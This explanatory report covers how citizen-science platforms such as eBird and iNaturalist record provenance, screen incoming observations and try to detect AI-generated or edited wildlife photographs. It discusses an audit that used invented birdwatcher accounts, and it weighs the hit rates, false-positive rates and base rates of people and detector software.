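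If the detector finds a watermark, the picture very probably passed through that company's tool, but the watermark doesn't show how much the tool changed. A photo that the tool cropped slightly and a picture of a bird that it invented might both have the same mark. A missing watermark doesn't rule out AI, because heavy editing can destroy the pattern and each detector finds only its own company's marks. A participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* also pointed out that anyone can train a model that adds no watermark.

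### Credentials that disappear at upload

A signed history is also useless to identifiers if the platform discards it. In *C2PA Content Credentials and media assets in iNaturalist*, a user described uploading one of C2PA's own test images. iNaturalist's page for the photograph showed the EXIF data (details that cameras store, such as exposure and time) but not the Content Credentials. When the user downloaded the image, the file contained neither.

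The spring 2026 thread contains the same report, that iNaturalist removes the credentials and keeps no record of them. Both accounts come from users, not iNaturalist, which may have changed its process since. The test is easy to repeat. A user uploads a signed image, looks at the photograph's page, then downloads the file and runs it through one of the free online checkers.

Metadata can reveal where somebody lives, which is a good reason to strip it. One participant in the 2025 discussion had spent "countless hours" removing it from their own pictures and was grateful that iNaturalist did it for them. Leaving the credentials in place might not work anyway, because if a platform shrinks a photograph for display, its hash changes and the original signature fails on the public copy.

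The platform could protect privacy and still record provenance by checking the signature when the file arrives, saving the result in a field, and then stripping the metadata from the public copy. The saved result might read "valid, camera capture, cropped", with no location or name. C2PA advises against completely removing an embedded history unless a link to a copy elsewhere replaces it. It also describes keeping a full version private and publishing a redacted one. Outsiders would have to trust the platform's check, so the platform should keep the original file in case a record is disputed.

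### Ana's record in full

With the fields TDWG now recommends and the one from Audiovisual Core, Ana's record might look like this. The first table holds everything except the identifications.

| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting | basisOfRecord | HumanObservation |
| Sighting | recordedBy | Ana |
| Sighting | eventDate | 2026-10-12 |
| Sighting | occurrenceRemarks | On an ivy leaf |
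| Photograph | associatedMedia | ladybird-1.jpg |
| Photograph | resourceCreationTechnique | Phone camera, cropped; credentials valid at upload |
| Chatbot's note | assertionType | feeding |
| Chatbot's note | assertionValue | eating aphids |
| Chatbot's note | assertionBy | ChatGPT |
| Chatbot's note | assertionRemarks | Ana did not see this; photograph does not show it |

Each identification then has a column of its own.

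| Field | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| identifiedBy | ExampleVision 4.2 | Ana | Tom |
| agentType | software | person | person |
| dateIdentified | 12 October, 14:05 | 12 October, 14:06 | 13 October, 09:30 |
| scientificName | *Harmonia axyridis* | *Harmonia axyridis* | *Harmonia axyridis* |
| identificationType | media | media | media |
| identificationVerificationStatus | unverified | unverified | agrees with observer |
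| identificationRemarks | Top suggestion | Accepted the model's suggestion | Brown legs, M-shaped mark; had seen earlier names |

Three identifications agree, but only Tom gave a reason, and he admitted in his remarks that he had seen the earlier names. An analyst can decide how much weight to give his agreement. If ExampleVision 4.2 proves unreliable on ladybirds, the platform can search for its name and also find Ana's acceptance of its identification. Ana's own note contains only what she saw, so the platform could delete the claim about aphids without changing anything else. Keeping that claim would do no harm, though, as long as everyone could see the claim, who or what made it, and the objection to it.

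Few people would want to fill in this many fields by hand, and they shouldn't have to. The platform already records which model it ran, when Ana clicked and who Tom is. Ana would only need to say whether she wrote the note herself and whether she saw what it describes.

### What an export leaves out

Suppose the platform now sends the record to another database in a simpler form, with one row per sighting. The row might contain HumanObservation, Ana, 12 October 2026, *Harmonia axyridis*, identified by Tom, "On an ivy leaf, eating aphids". This row omits both machines, so a reader would conclude that Ana watched the beetle feed and that Tom worked out what it was.

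The model goes unrecorded because the row has room for only one identification. Real records have lost information in a similar way. *Use Case* notes that iNaturalist did not share its list of identifications with GBIF, so GBIF users could not see earlier suggestions or disagreements. Darwin Core did not require this omission. TDWG's *Darwin Core text guide* (2020) describes how to send a second file that can hold any number of identifications per specimen, one per row.

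In the older format, extra files can link only to the central record, so Tom's identification could not point to the photograph he examined. This hardly matters when there is only one photograph, but if there are five and one has been altered, it would help to know which identifications were based on the altered one. The format that TDWG ratified in May 2026 allows such links, but a platform still has to fill them in and GBIF has to accept them.

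The record that the chatbot made the claim is lost for a different reason. If an export has no column for a separate assertion, its designer will naturally add the assertion's text to the general notes. That is worse than leaving the text out, because the export then includes the claim without showing who or what made it. If an export can't include the maker of a note, it should omit the note too.

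More information can be lost when a researcher downloads the data. GBIF's simple download format keeps basisOfRecord and identifiedBy but leaves out the verification status and identification remarks, which appear only in the fuller format. Many people choose the simple format because it opens easily in a spreadsheet. Platforms should therefore put the model's name in identifiedBy when only a model has named the organism, or when a person has merely accepted the model's answer. That way, even users who never read the documentation will see it.

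Corrections also need to reach the platform that holds the original record. If a GBIF user notices that the photograph shows no aphids but nobody tells the platform, the next export will repeat the mistake. TDWG's *Lists of sessions by session type* (2026) includes a symposium on responsible AI and "round-tripping", the usual term for sending such improvements back to the source. A platform can find most of its own data losses with little effort by exporting a few dozen records with known flags, downloading them from GBIF in both formats, and comparing the fields with the originals.

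## Screening records as they arrive

Provenance fields are useful only if somebody fills them in truthfully, so repositories also screen incoming records automatically. An entry filter runs a quick check on every record and sends the few that fail to a person. eBird's filter is the best documented. Most eBird reports come without a photograph or recording, so the filter has little to check besides the species, number of birds, place and date.

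### eBird's filter, from checklist to reviewer

Massa (2025), in *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Volunteer reviewers maintain a spreadsheet for each county or group of counties. For each species and date, it gives the highest count they would expect on one checklist.
2. An observer enters a species and a count. If the count is within the limit, the report goes straight into the public data.
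3. If the count is over the limit, the app asks the observer for a supporting comment. Where the limit is zero, this happens with any report of the species.
4. The report goes to a volunteer who knows the area. The volunteer can confirm it, leave it unconfirmed or email the observer for details.
5. If the observer doesn't reply within 14 days, the report becomes unconfirmed unless the reviewer writes again. It stays on the observer's own list, but eBird leaves it out of its public data.

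A report can exceed the limit because the bird is in the wrong region, the season is wrong, or the count is too high. In Windsor County, Vermont, the limit for the varied thrush, a western species, is always zero. Bicknell's thrush breeds in Vermont but should be in the Caribbean in winter, so a January report would need a comment. A report of ten veeries, another thrush, on one summer checklist would also need one.

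Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality in a citizen science project*, reported that the filters flagged about 5 percent of observations each year, and that reviewers marked about half of those as invalid. Reviewers set the limits using past eBird data and their own experience. They can also tighten the limits temporarily, for example during big public counts, when many beginners misreport the common red-bellied woodpecker as the red-headed woodpecker, which is uncommon in Vermont.

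The filter should work equally well on a machine's mistake, provided that the mistake places a species where it isn't expected. If someone had submitted Brazil's AI-made red-winged blackbird to eBird, a limit of zero would have sent it to a reviewer. But the filter doesn't check images, so a generated photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker in Vermont would pass.

Step 3 also gives less protection now that a chatbot can write the supporting comment.

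### Checks on photographs, locations and accounts

Since 2025, eBird has also run the Merlin app's photo model on every uploaded photograph. Tony's *eBird data will never be reliable for some species* dates the change to April. The model draws a box around each bird it finds and gives each box a species name and a score. eBird shows the observer a suggestion only if the model has high confidence both that the reported species is absent from the photograph and that another species, known to occur at that location on that date, is present. The observer can reject the suggestion and keep the original name.

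This check is good at catching honest mistakes, such as dragging a photograph onto the wrong species, but it is much less useful against false pictures. If somebody had uploaded the altered Brazilian oriole to eBird as a red-winged blackbird, the model would probably have found nothing wrong, because the picture looks like one. If they had uploaded it under its correct name, epaulet oriole, the model might have identified a red-winged blackbird, but eBird would have shown no message because that species doesn't occur in Brazil. The check also adds little when the observer got the name from the Merlin app, because both use the same technology.

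iNaturalist has a model of where species live. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* (2024) introduced a way to rank records of more than 90,000 species by how unexpected their locations are. Identifiers can then look through the strangest ones, including records that are already Research Grade, the platform's label for complete records with enough agreement on the identification. This is a search tool and doesn't hold anything back at upload. A user who examined the 20 most unusual records in Alaska thought that 18 were probably errors and two were possibly interesting discoveries.

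The model misses some known populations. It marked Italian cave salamanders in Germany as unexpected, although iNaturalist had over 60 observations from a well-documented introduced population. A user reported in the forum thread *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking* that the model left out the main British Columbia population of a fern, *Polystichum californicum*.

A repository can also compare each new image with those it already holds. A perceptual hash summarises the pattern of light and dark in a picture, so it finds copies that somebody has resized or compressed, whereas an ordinary hash finds only exact copies. This can catch a stolen photograph, or one generated picture posted from several accounts. But a match can be innocent, such as when two friends share a photograph of a bird they both saw, so the repository should ask about the image rather than automatically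 refuse it.

Limits on posting speed catch only the fastest software-run accounts. eBird also screens visitors to its website with Anubis, a program that tries to keep out bots. Anubis may reduce automated traffic, but a person typing in an invented checklist would still get through.

| Check | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| eBird's range and count filter | False pictures and machine identifications that don't fit the place, date or usual numbers | Anything plausible |
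| Merlin photo check | Wrong names on clear, real photographs | Convincing false pictures, and records with no photograph |
| iNaturalist's location model | Machine identifications and altered pictures that put a species far from its range | False records inside the range |
| Duplicate-image check | Copied photographs and reposted generated pictures | Newly generated pictures |
| Posting-speed limit | Fast software-run accounts | Slow bots and people |

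None of these checks can catch machine-written field notes, except when the species itself is out of place.

### An audit with 196 invented birdwatchers

*Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects* reports an unusually direct test of eBird's filter, in which Henry Streby, an ornithologist at the University of Toledo in Ohio, and three anonymous colleagues sent it observations they had made up. The observations date from 2017. The preprint appeared on 5 August 2026, with a revised version on 24 August.

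The researchers created 196 eBird accounts, four for each US state except Hawaii. They chose names that suggested different sexes and races, because they also wanted to test whether reviewers treated people differently. Each account got a starting list of 50 to 100 common species that its owner had supposedly seen before joining.

Each invented observer then submitted four to six ordinary checklists, at about two a month. To write one, the researchers found a recent checklist from a popular birding spot and, without visiting the spot, copied about 75 percent of the species listed and gave the same duration, distance and party size.

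In April or May, each observer submitted one more checklist, which included one species just outside its expected place or dates in eBird. One of these species was a fox sparrow in Delaware County, Ohio, on 9 May, when the filter listed the species as expected only until the first week of May. When the app prompted for a comment, the researchers picked one of four at random: "Saw Clearly", "Seen Clearly", "Clearly Observed" or "Saw Well".

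Altogether they submitted 19,491 observations. They later excluded 103 on the orders of their university's ethics board, which left 19,388.

| Type of invented observation | Analysed | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by the filter | 19,295 | 19,295 (100%) | 0 |
| Slightly unexpected | 93 | 27 (29%) | 66 (71%) |

The researchers checked the results in October 2017, October 2018 and January 2020, and nothing changed after the first check. Apparently nobody noticed that 196 new accounts were reporting from a few internet addresses. A limit on posting speed wouldn't have helped, since each account posted so little. Screening for near-copies of other people's checklists might have helped, although friends who go birding together also submit very similar lists.

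The filter rejected none of the 19,295 attempts involving expected species, so the chance of rejection was probably below one in 6,000, if we treat the attempts as independent. The data are old, but this part of the filter seems to work the same way today. The Merlin check does not affect reports without a photograph.

### What the unexpected records can support

Streby and colleagues also conclude that eBird accepts between 0 and 29 percent of *true* observations that don't fit its expectations. The audit didn't measure this, because it included no true observations. The researchers assumed that reviewers would treat real sightings like their invented ones, and that acceptance would fall towards zero for birds further from the expected range.

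This is a reasonable assumption for some sightings. If a newcomer with no camera sees an early migrant and writes "saw well", a reviewer can't tell that report from an invented one. But many people who find unusual birds have photographs or recordings, or can describe what they saw. According to Massa, reviewers may also confirm a report because they know the observer or other people have seen the same bird. The invented observers had none of these advantages. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reported that reviewers validated 57 percent of the records they evaluated. That figure includes false reports and high counts, so it doesn't give the rate for true sightings either, but it suggests that 29 percent is too low as a general upper limit.

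A bigger problem is that the 93 records are only part of the audit, which began with 195 unexpected observations. The ethics board made Streby discard the other 102. According to the preprint's supplement, the board's order covered data gathered after the researchers had sent any email in the review process. The discarded records therefore seem to be those where a reviewer asked for details and the invented observer answered, which is how eBird's review is supposed to work. The acceptance rate for the full set could be anywhere from 14 percent (27 of 195), if reviewers eventually rejected all 102, to 66 percent (129 of 195), if they accepted them all.

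It is also unclear how many of the 66 unaccepted records reviewers actually rejected. According to the preprint, 34 percent of the unexpected observations received no apparent scrutiny. If that is a share of the original 195, it comes to 66 records, the same number counted as rejected. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish rejected reports from those nobody had dealt with. They argue that the effect on the database is the same, which is true, but the remedy would be more reviewers if the problem is a backlog and different reviewers if it is biased judgment.

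The lost emails would have been especially useful for judging the risk from chatbots. When a reviewer asked for details, the researchers replied with a short description paraphrased from Cornell's own bird guide, much as a chatbot might. Without the emails, they can't report whether those replies persuaded anyone.

The audit doesn't support the much stronger claim in Streby and colleagues' discussion that eBird's maps almost entirely reflect its own expectations and would look much the same if people submitted random observations. A filter can keep a species off the map where it isn't expected, but it doesn't determine how often birders report that species where it is expected. Birders don't report owls as often as robins, as they would if their observations were random.

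The paper also says that eBird typically removes rejected records from users' accounts, so nobody can recover them. Massa says that rejected records stay in the account and that reviewers can confirm them later if better evidence arrives. The audit seems to fit Massa's description, since the researchers left all their observations in place until they deleted them in 2020.

### The dispute over the audit, and eBird's defence

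The Cornell Lab doesn't appear to have published a reply. In a comment posted under *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore argued that the audit showed only that the system worked as advertised, and that the authors could have learned how it works by asking. He called their conclusions "overreaching in the extreme". Streby answered that people with close ties to eBird were blaming the researchers for reporting bad news.

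Lin-Moore is right about most of the conclusions, but the audit was worth doing. Kelling and colleagues had written that eBird's submission design "ensures that all data meet high standards of completeness and accuracy". The filter can't ensure accuracy if it accepts every invented report of an expected bird.

He also objected to deceiving volunteer reviewers. The team replies that audits of websites normally involve deception, and that they were studying eBird's decisions, not the individual reviewers. They took some precautions, such as entering "X" instead of a count so that the false reports wouldn't affect estimates of abundance. But more than 19,000 false reports stayed in the public database until January 2020. That was only about one in 26,000 of the half billion observations eBird had by March 2018, but deleting them from eBird didn't delete them from copies researchers had already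 downloaded. A future audit could avoid this if a few senior staff knew about it and kept the test records out of every export.

The argument has a bitter history. In the preprint's first version, Streby and colleagues wrote that people at Cornell had made "bogus" allegations of research misconduct against him in 2019, which led to seven years of investigations and appeals. This is their own account, and they shortened it in the revised version.

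eBird's earlier publications contain a good defence of its approach. Most users want to know where birds live and how their numbers change, and a few scattered errors matter little among billions of observations. In testimony to Canada's parliament in 2023, which openparliament.ca reproduces, eBird's director said that birds people fail to notice are a bigger challenge than birds they report wrongly. eBird therefore treats its users as a network of sensors with different sensitivities. Kelling and colleagues estimated how many species each observer would find in an hour under similar conditions, so that analysts could allow for differences in skill. Streby and colleagues describe this measure as the proportion of *expected* species that someone reports, but the 2015 paper counts all the species.

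These corrections assume that people are reporting what they believe they saw. Someone who invents a long checklist for a short walk would look like an expert. Analysts' own filters have the same limitation. *Broad and Fine Scale Range Shifts of a Species at Risk Across North America*, a study of the long-billed curlew, cut 264,661 eBird checklists to 42,768 by removing, among others, incomplete lists and those from very long outings. This makes the remaining checklists easier to compare, but an invented list that copies the details of a normal outing would pass these filters.

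Scattered errors don't cancel out if they all lean the same way. Tony looks through eBird's recent photographs nearly every day. In his informal tally, between 7 and 15 percent of the photographs he checked of two similar hawks were misidentified, and most of the mistakes were Cooper's hawks labeled as sharp-shinned hawks. Both species are expected across much of North America, so the range filter usually flags neither.

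### Why plausible fakes pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much we should trust a record because it passed a filter:

odds that it is false after passing = odds before × (share of false records that pass ÷ share of true records that pass)

The audit suggests that practically all the false reports among the expected ones pass the filter. True ones pass too, since the filter applies the same limits to both. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. If one expected report in 500 was false before the filter, one in 500 is false afterwards.

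The system as a whole can still be useful. Suppose eBird receives 100,000 reports and flags 5,000. Suppose also that 1 percent of the unflagged reports and 40 percent of the flagged ones are false, and that reviewers confirm 80 percent of the true flagged reports and 10 percent of the false ones. These error rates are invented, but they imply that reviewers confirm 52 percent of flagged reports, which is close to eBird's published figures.

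| Reports | Submitted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and true | 94,050 | 94,050 |
| Expected and false | 950 | 950 |
| Flagged and true | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Flagged and false | 2,000 | 200 |

Screening cuts the share of false reports from about 3 percent to 1.2 percent, but 950 of the 1,150 remaining errors are among the expected reports, where the filter has no effect.

Now suppose somebody adds 1,000 fabricated reports of common birds. All of them pass. Screening raises their share of the reports from 0.99 percent to 1.01 percent, because reviewers discard some of the other reports.

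Generated records tend to report species that are expected for the place and date. If someone asks a chatbot for a May checklist from a park in Ohio, it will probably list birds that are common there in May, because those are the birds that appear in its training texts. Anyone who wants to submit false records to eBird can look up which species are expected, as Streby's team did. Contributors who generate a picture of a bird they think they saw, with no wish to deceive, will usually have a local species in mind too.

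Accidental alterations are less predictable, and a range filter can still catch those that put a species on the wrong continent, as with the Brazilian blackbird. To catch plausible fakes, a repository needs evidence that differs between real and invented sightings, such as an original camera file or a pattern across many accounts.

### What a stricter range filter would cost

If fabricated eBird reports have the same mix of species, places and dates as real ones, any rule based on those details will flag the same proportion of both. Narrowing the places and dates eBird expects would therefore catch more fabrications only by flagging more real reports too. To catch half of the fabrications, eBird would have to flag half of all reports, which would greatly increase its reviewers' workload.

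A modest tightening would affect only records at the edges of each species' range and season, where real changes usually appear and fabricated reports of common birds rarely do. The Joro spider, an Asian species spreading through the southeastern United States, has turned up in Boston, and iNaturalist's model ranked those records among the most unusual for the species. Had iNaturalist refused them automatically, it would have lost an early warning of where the spider was going. In the Alaskan example, automatic refusal would have removed 18 probable errors along with the two records most worth investigating.

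A filter can distort the timing of a change even if it never refuses records automatically. Suppose a bird colonises a county in 2018, and birders make 100 true reports of it every year. The limit is zero until 2021, so reviewers examine every report and confirm half. In 2021 they raise the limit and all 100 pass. The public data will show 50 reports a year for three years and then 100, as if the population had doubled. Streby and colleagues describe a similar problem when a species disappears from an area: mistaken reports of it keep passing until somebody lowers the limit.

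Reviewers could reduce the first distortion by rechecking old unconfirmed reports whenever they raise a limit. Finer geographic filters would also help, because they catch more misplaced birds and let reviewers spend less time on ordinary ones. Massa reports that eBird Vermont hopes eventually to allow mountain birds at high elevations while still flagging them in nearby valleys. A volunteer told the Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources that the state had about 20 regional filters when he started in 2015, and that he hoped to create separate ones for smaller areas.

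No one yet knows how much these delays affect published range maps. Lin-Moore suggested a good way to find out, which is to choose birds whose ranges are known to have expanded and compare the dates in eBird with those from independent surveys.

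## Detecting generated and altered photographs and sounds

Entry filters let through false records that have a plausible species, place and date, so checkers have to examine the evidence to catch them. A checker who doubts a photograph can look at the animal and its surroundings, the file's metadata, the observer's other records and similar pictures online, or run detector software. Better image generators have already made some of these checks much less reliable but have hardly affected others.

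### Extra legs and false backgrounds

Generated images of animals used to contain obvious mistakes. The Star's *Why scientists are worried about AI-generated photos of animals* (2025) includes a fake image of a damselfly with too many legs, badly drawn wings and the wrong antennae.

A year later, Anderson's second fake mantis was much more plausible than his first, and its mistakes were harder to find. But the two pictures may have come from different tools, so they are a poor measure of progress. The iNaturalist forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* has a better, though informal, comparison. The poster tests each new version of Google's Gemini by typing in only scientific names, and called the improvement from 3.1 to 3.5 Flash "absolutely massive".

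Another participant, who had spent two years learning to identify non-biting midges, generated an image of one. They found errors in the number of antennal segments, the wing veins and the genitalia, but were dismayed that the software had included the spurs on the legs. They thought only people very familiar with midges would notice anything wrong.

Checking anatomy therefore still works when the picture is sharp and an expert in the group happens to look at it, but it fails on poor pictures, which are common on wildlife platforms. As a third participant pointed out, an orange blur on a branch is enough to identify a red squirrel, so a fake doesn't need much detail. Anatomy is probably becoming unreliable faster than any other signal people use.

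Backgrounds can also be wrong, such as when a bird is perched on a plant that doesn't grow in that country, but they are easy to replace. In British Birds' *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, Stephen Menzie used Photoshop to put the White Cliffs of Dover behind a red-footed booby he had photographed off Australia. Adding a background like this took about 15 seconds in 2024. He doubted that his other version, with the bird flying past Blackpool, would convince any records committee. A committee would have less reason to doubt a common gull in the same place.

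### Metadata, other records and image searches

The EXIF data a camera stores in each file can expose a careless fake, such as a picture whose capture date is a month after the supposed sighting. But plausible EXIF data prove very little. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) collected 1,035,208 web images whose EXIF data named a smartphone maker. Automatic filters marked 99,809 of these, nearly one in ten, as illustrations, logos, screenshots or other non-photographs. Probably few of those were meant to deceive, since editing software can also write a phone's name into a file.

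EXIF data is also easy to forge. A participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* described a tool that copies it from one image to another. The same person regularly replaces their phone's coordinates with more accurate ones from a watch, so edited metadata isn't evidence of dishonesty. EXIF data was never strong evidence, so AI has not weakened it much. Signed image histories are a better way to document where an image came from.

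An observer's other records are harder to fake than a single photograph. One identifier in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* investigates any morel reported in October, unless it is one of the two species that fruit then. If something looks odd, they check the rest of the account for contradictions, such as implausible travel between places on the same day. This catches careless fakes and students padding out an assignment. It misses honest photographers who used an AI tool, because they were where they said they were, and it works poorly on new accounts, which have few records to check. The method should stay useful for a long time, since a better image generator doesn't make an observer's history more believable. A patient person can still invent a believable history, as Streby's team did for 196 fictional birdwatchers.

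Several photographs of the same animal from different angles also suggest that an observation is real, but platforms should not rely on this signal for long. One participant in the Gemini thread called it among the most "sure-fire" signs, arguing that AI couldn't keep an animal consistent between pictures. That was doubtful even when they wrote it. Gemini already accepts a photograph as a starting point, so someone can ask it for another view of an animal it has just drawn.

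Reverse image search is still useful for detecting stolen photographs, which seem to be much more common than generated ones. Participants in the Gemini thread compared 422 pages of copyright flags on iNaturalist with 12 pages of AI flags over the same period, although the AI flag is new and generated pictures are harder to notice. The search sometimes misses stolen photographs. One participant in the other thread said it found no match for pictures they were 99 percent sure had been copied.

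The search is likely to miss even a generated picture based on a real photograph. *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* describes a test in which the author gave Gemini two of their own photographs, a close-up of a moth and a slightly blurred jumping spider, and asked in one sentence for a new image based on each. The author expected a search to find nothing because the results were new pictures, not copies. Gemini also reproduced the blur and sensor noise of the spider photograph, so people can't rely on another popular clue, that generated pictures look too good.

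### The grasshopper sparrow

An altered photograph or recording can get past nearly all of these checks. In eBird's grasshopper sparrow example, an AI tool replaced the food in the bird's bill with a false lower bill and added a dark stripe to its face.

In an edited photograph of a grasshopper sparrow, a checker looking for bad anatomy would find a normal bill and a stripe that would be right on many other sparrows. The place and date would be correct, the EXIF data might still describe the real camera, and the observer's other records would fit, because the observer did see a grasshopper sparrow. A reverse image search would help only if the photographer had also posted the original somewhere. A fully generated picture needs a convincing bird, perch and account of the sighting, whereas an edited photograph takes most of these from a real sighting.

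The damage extends beyond the name. An identifier might reject a correct identification because of the stripe, and a researcher who studies what sparrows eat would lose a record of a meal.

Detector software has the same trouble with small edits. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 20 pairs of images, each a real photograph and an AI-edited version of it. A detector succeeded only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the detectors accepted both. In one pair, somebody had erased two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront to make it look as if a fire hazard had gone, and none of the 24 detectors told the two versions apart. The sample is small, but the detectors failed consistently enough for the result to be taken seriously.

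### How well people recognise generated images

The studies below don't test wildlife photographs, so the best available evidence concerns other subjects. Assessing how well people detect AI images requires both the hit rate, which is the share of AI images they recognise, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of real photographs they mistake for AI images.

The largest study, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports only overall accuracy. It analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. Players were right 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, which is discouraging for wildlife platforms. According to Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip*, the images people most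 often got wrong were genuine photographs that looked unnatural, for instance because of strange lighting.

Four other studies report both rates. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked the most convincing AI versions by hand and showed 165 people portraits from a set of 120, half of them men and half women. Osińska, Kortas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, showed 36 people 24 images, some of cats and dogs, for ten seconds each. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared everyday scenes with special ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) used data from young adults who judged 20 portraits each.

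| Images | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits, young adults | 85% | 14% |
| Pets | 81% | 44% |
| Everyday scenes | 58% | 20% |
| Hand-picked portraits | 52% | 44% |
| Special scenes | 40% | 21% |

The pet pictures are the closest to wildlife, but that row includes only two real and two generated pictures, so one odd photograph could have changed the result completely. The two portrait rows differ mainly because Pavão chose hard cases. A contributor who generates several pictures and uploads the best one makes the same kind of selection.

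These figures probably overstate how well identifiers on a wildlife platform would detect fakes. The participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, and their only task was to find them, whereas an identifier working through a page of common birds is thinking about species. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their quick answers were little better than guesses.

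People who know a subject well can still fail to spot generated images. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, 1,021 German undergraduates judged eight real and eight generated microscope images of mouse kidney tissue. Even those with biomedical training were unreliable. They were students, however, and a specialist who has made 26,000 mantis identifications might do better.

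Training people to recognize fakes seems to help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), US government analysts became better at telling real images from generated ones after a 30-minute session with seven real examples and 50 generated ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a few examples raised the hit rate from 42 to 56 percent and cut the false-positive rate from 22 to 18 percent. A platform could train its curators in a similar way cheaply. The training should include plenty of ugly but genuine photographs, so that curators don't just learn to be suspicious.

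The user who started the Gemini thread also proposed a controlled test on iNaturalist itself. Staff, or users working with them, would upload a limited number of generated observations from designated accounts and count how many were flagged by users and how many reached Research Grade. This would be much better evidence than the thread, where everybody knew some of the pictures were fake.

The test would also need real photographs, or it would measure only the hit rate. Two hundred generated pictures would be enough to estimate the hit rate to within about seven percentage points. The false-positive rate is harder to estimate. If users wrongly flag one real photograph in 10,000, a test with 200 real photographs would almost certainly produce no false positives, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that users never make this mistake.

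### How well detectors do

A typical image detector gives each image a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the image counts as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs.

Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects.

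| Software | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors, on average | 28% | 12% |
| Six language models specialised for image forensics, on average | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models, on average | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 1.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a lower false-positive rate than any group of people in the earlier table, although the images were different. It still missed 40 percent of the fakes, and it may do worse on wildlife. General-purpose models sometimes relied on a visible watermark or caption, and their average hit rate on 126 images fell by almost 13 points when the researchers cropped such material out. Some of the famous fakes may also have been in the models' training data, whereas a newly generated bird photograph would not be, and it would have no watermark or caption to help them.

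General-purpose models also use background knowledge to judge images. One correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign burning, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. On a wildlife platform, similar reasoning could make a model reject a real photograph of a bird because the species had never been recorded in that country. The false-positive rate might then be highest for the most interesting records.

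Older detectors work less well on newer images. One visual detector averaged 95 percent accuracy on eight earlier collections, with real and AI images weighted equally, but only 61 percent on a newer one. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, ran 15 image detectors on a collection of highly realistic pictures, and many did little better than chance. Most of the trained detectors had learned from images of cars, cats, chairs and horses made by an older kind of generator.

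Phones make the problem worse, because they now combine several exposures and use learned software to remove noise and blur. The position paper *Deepfakes* (2025) found that unprocessed iPhone files considerably reduced the accuracy of most detectors it tested. von Stryk and Keuper then ran 12 detectors on real smartphone photographs, using 9,115 pictures for all but one slow detector. Several detectors wrongly flagged no more than 11 percent when thresholds were set on old generated images, but the 12 detectors flagged between 17 and 91 percent when thresholds were set on modern ones. Most of the photographs came from old phones, so the result doesn't establish how often detectors wrongly flag photographs from the phones birders carry now.

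A platform could demand a low false-positive rate, but it would then catch far fewer AI-generated images. On a modern test set, with the threshold set to flag only 1 percent of real images, none of von Stryk and Keuper's detectors caught more than 3.8 percent of the AI-generated ones.

### Sounds

All these measurements concern pictures. For sounds, eBird suggests checking the spectrogram, a picture of a recording with time running across and pitch running upwards. Normal background noise appears as a grey haze, but extreme noise reduction often leaves an unnaturally white background with odd blips. This check can reveal heavy noise reduction, but a generated recording could include a convincing haze.

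A listener can also check whether the other birds and insects in the background fit the recording's stated place and season, much as a botanist would check the plant under a photographed bird. This probably works best on long, unedited recordings because they contain more details that could be wrong. *DetectZoo* also covers audio detectors, but a platform should test any detector on its own bird recordings before relying on it.

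### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that one image in 10,000 on iNaturalist is generated, and that a detector has a 90 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate. This is much better than anything in Yu and colleagues' test. The platform runs it on all 610 million images:

- Generated images: 610,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 61,000, of which the detector flags 90 percent, or 54,900.
- Real images: 609,939,000, of which the detector flags 1 percent, or about 6.1 million.
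- Share of flags that are right: 54,900 ÷ 6,154,290 = 0.9 percent.

Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, and volunteers would need about 103,000 hours to check them all at a minute each. With Gemini 3.8 Flash's measured rates, about one flag in 260 would be correct.

The detector is still useful, because a flag multiplies the odds that an image is generated by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. But those odds start at about one in 10,000, so a flagged image has only about a 0.9% chance of being generated. A platform can therefore get much more from the same detector by using it where fakes are more common. The shares in the second and third rows below are assumptions too.

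| What the platform checks | Share generated | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 610 million images | 1 in 10,000 | 54,900 | 6.1 million | 0.9% |
| 100,000 rare or consequential records | 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1,000 records that a reviewer already doubts | 1 in 5 | 180 | 8 | 96% |

Records in the second row might include first sightings for a country, or sightings that could affect a conservation decision. We can reasonably expect more false pictures there, because people who fake records for attention will choose rarities, and an accidental edit that changes the species in a picture can easily place that species outside its range, as with the Brazilian blackbird. Reviewers would have 1,890 flags to examine, which would take about 32 hours at a minute each. That total is small enough for them to spend much longer on each flag.

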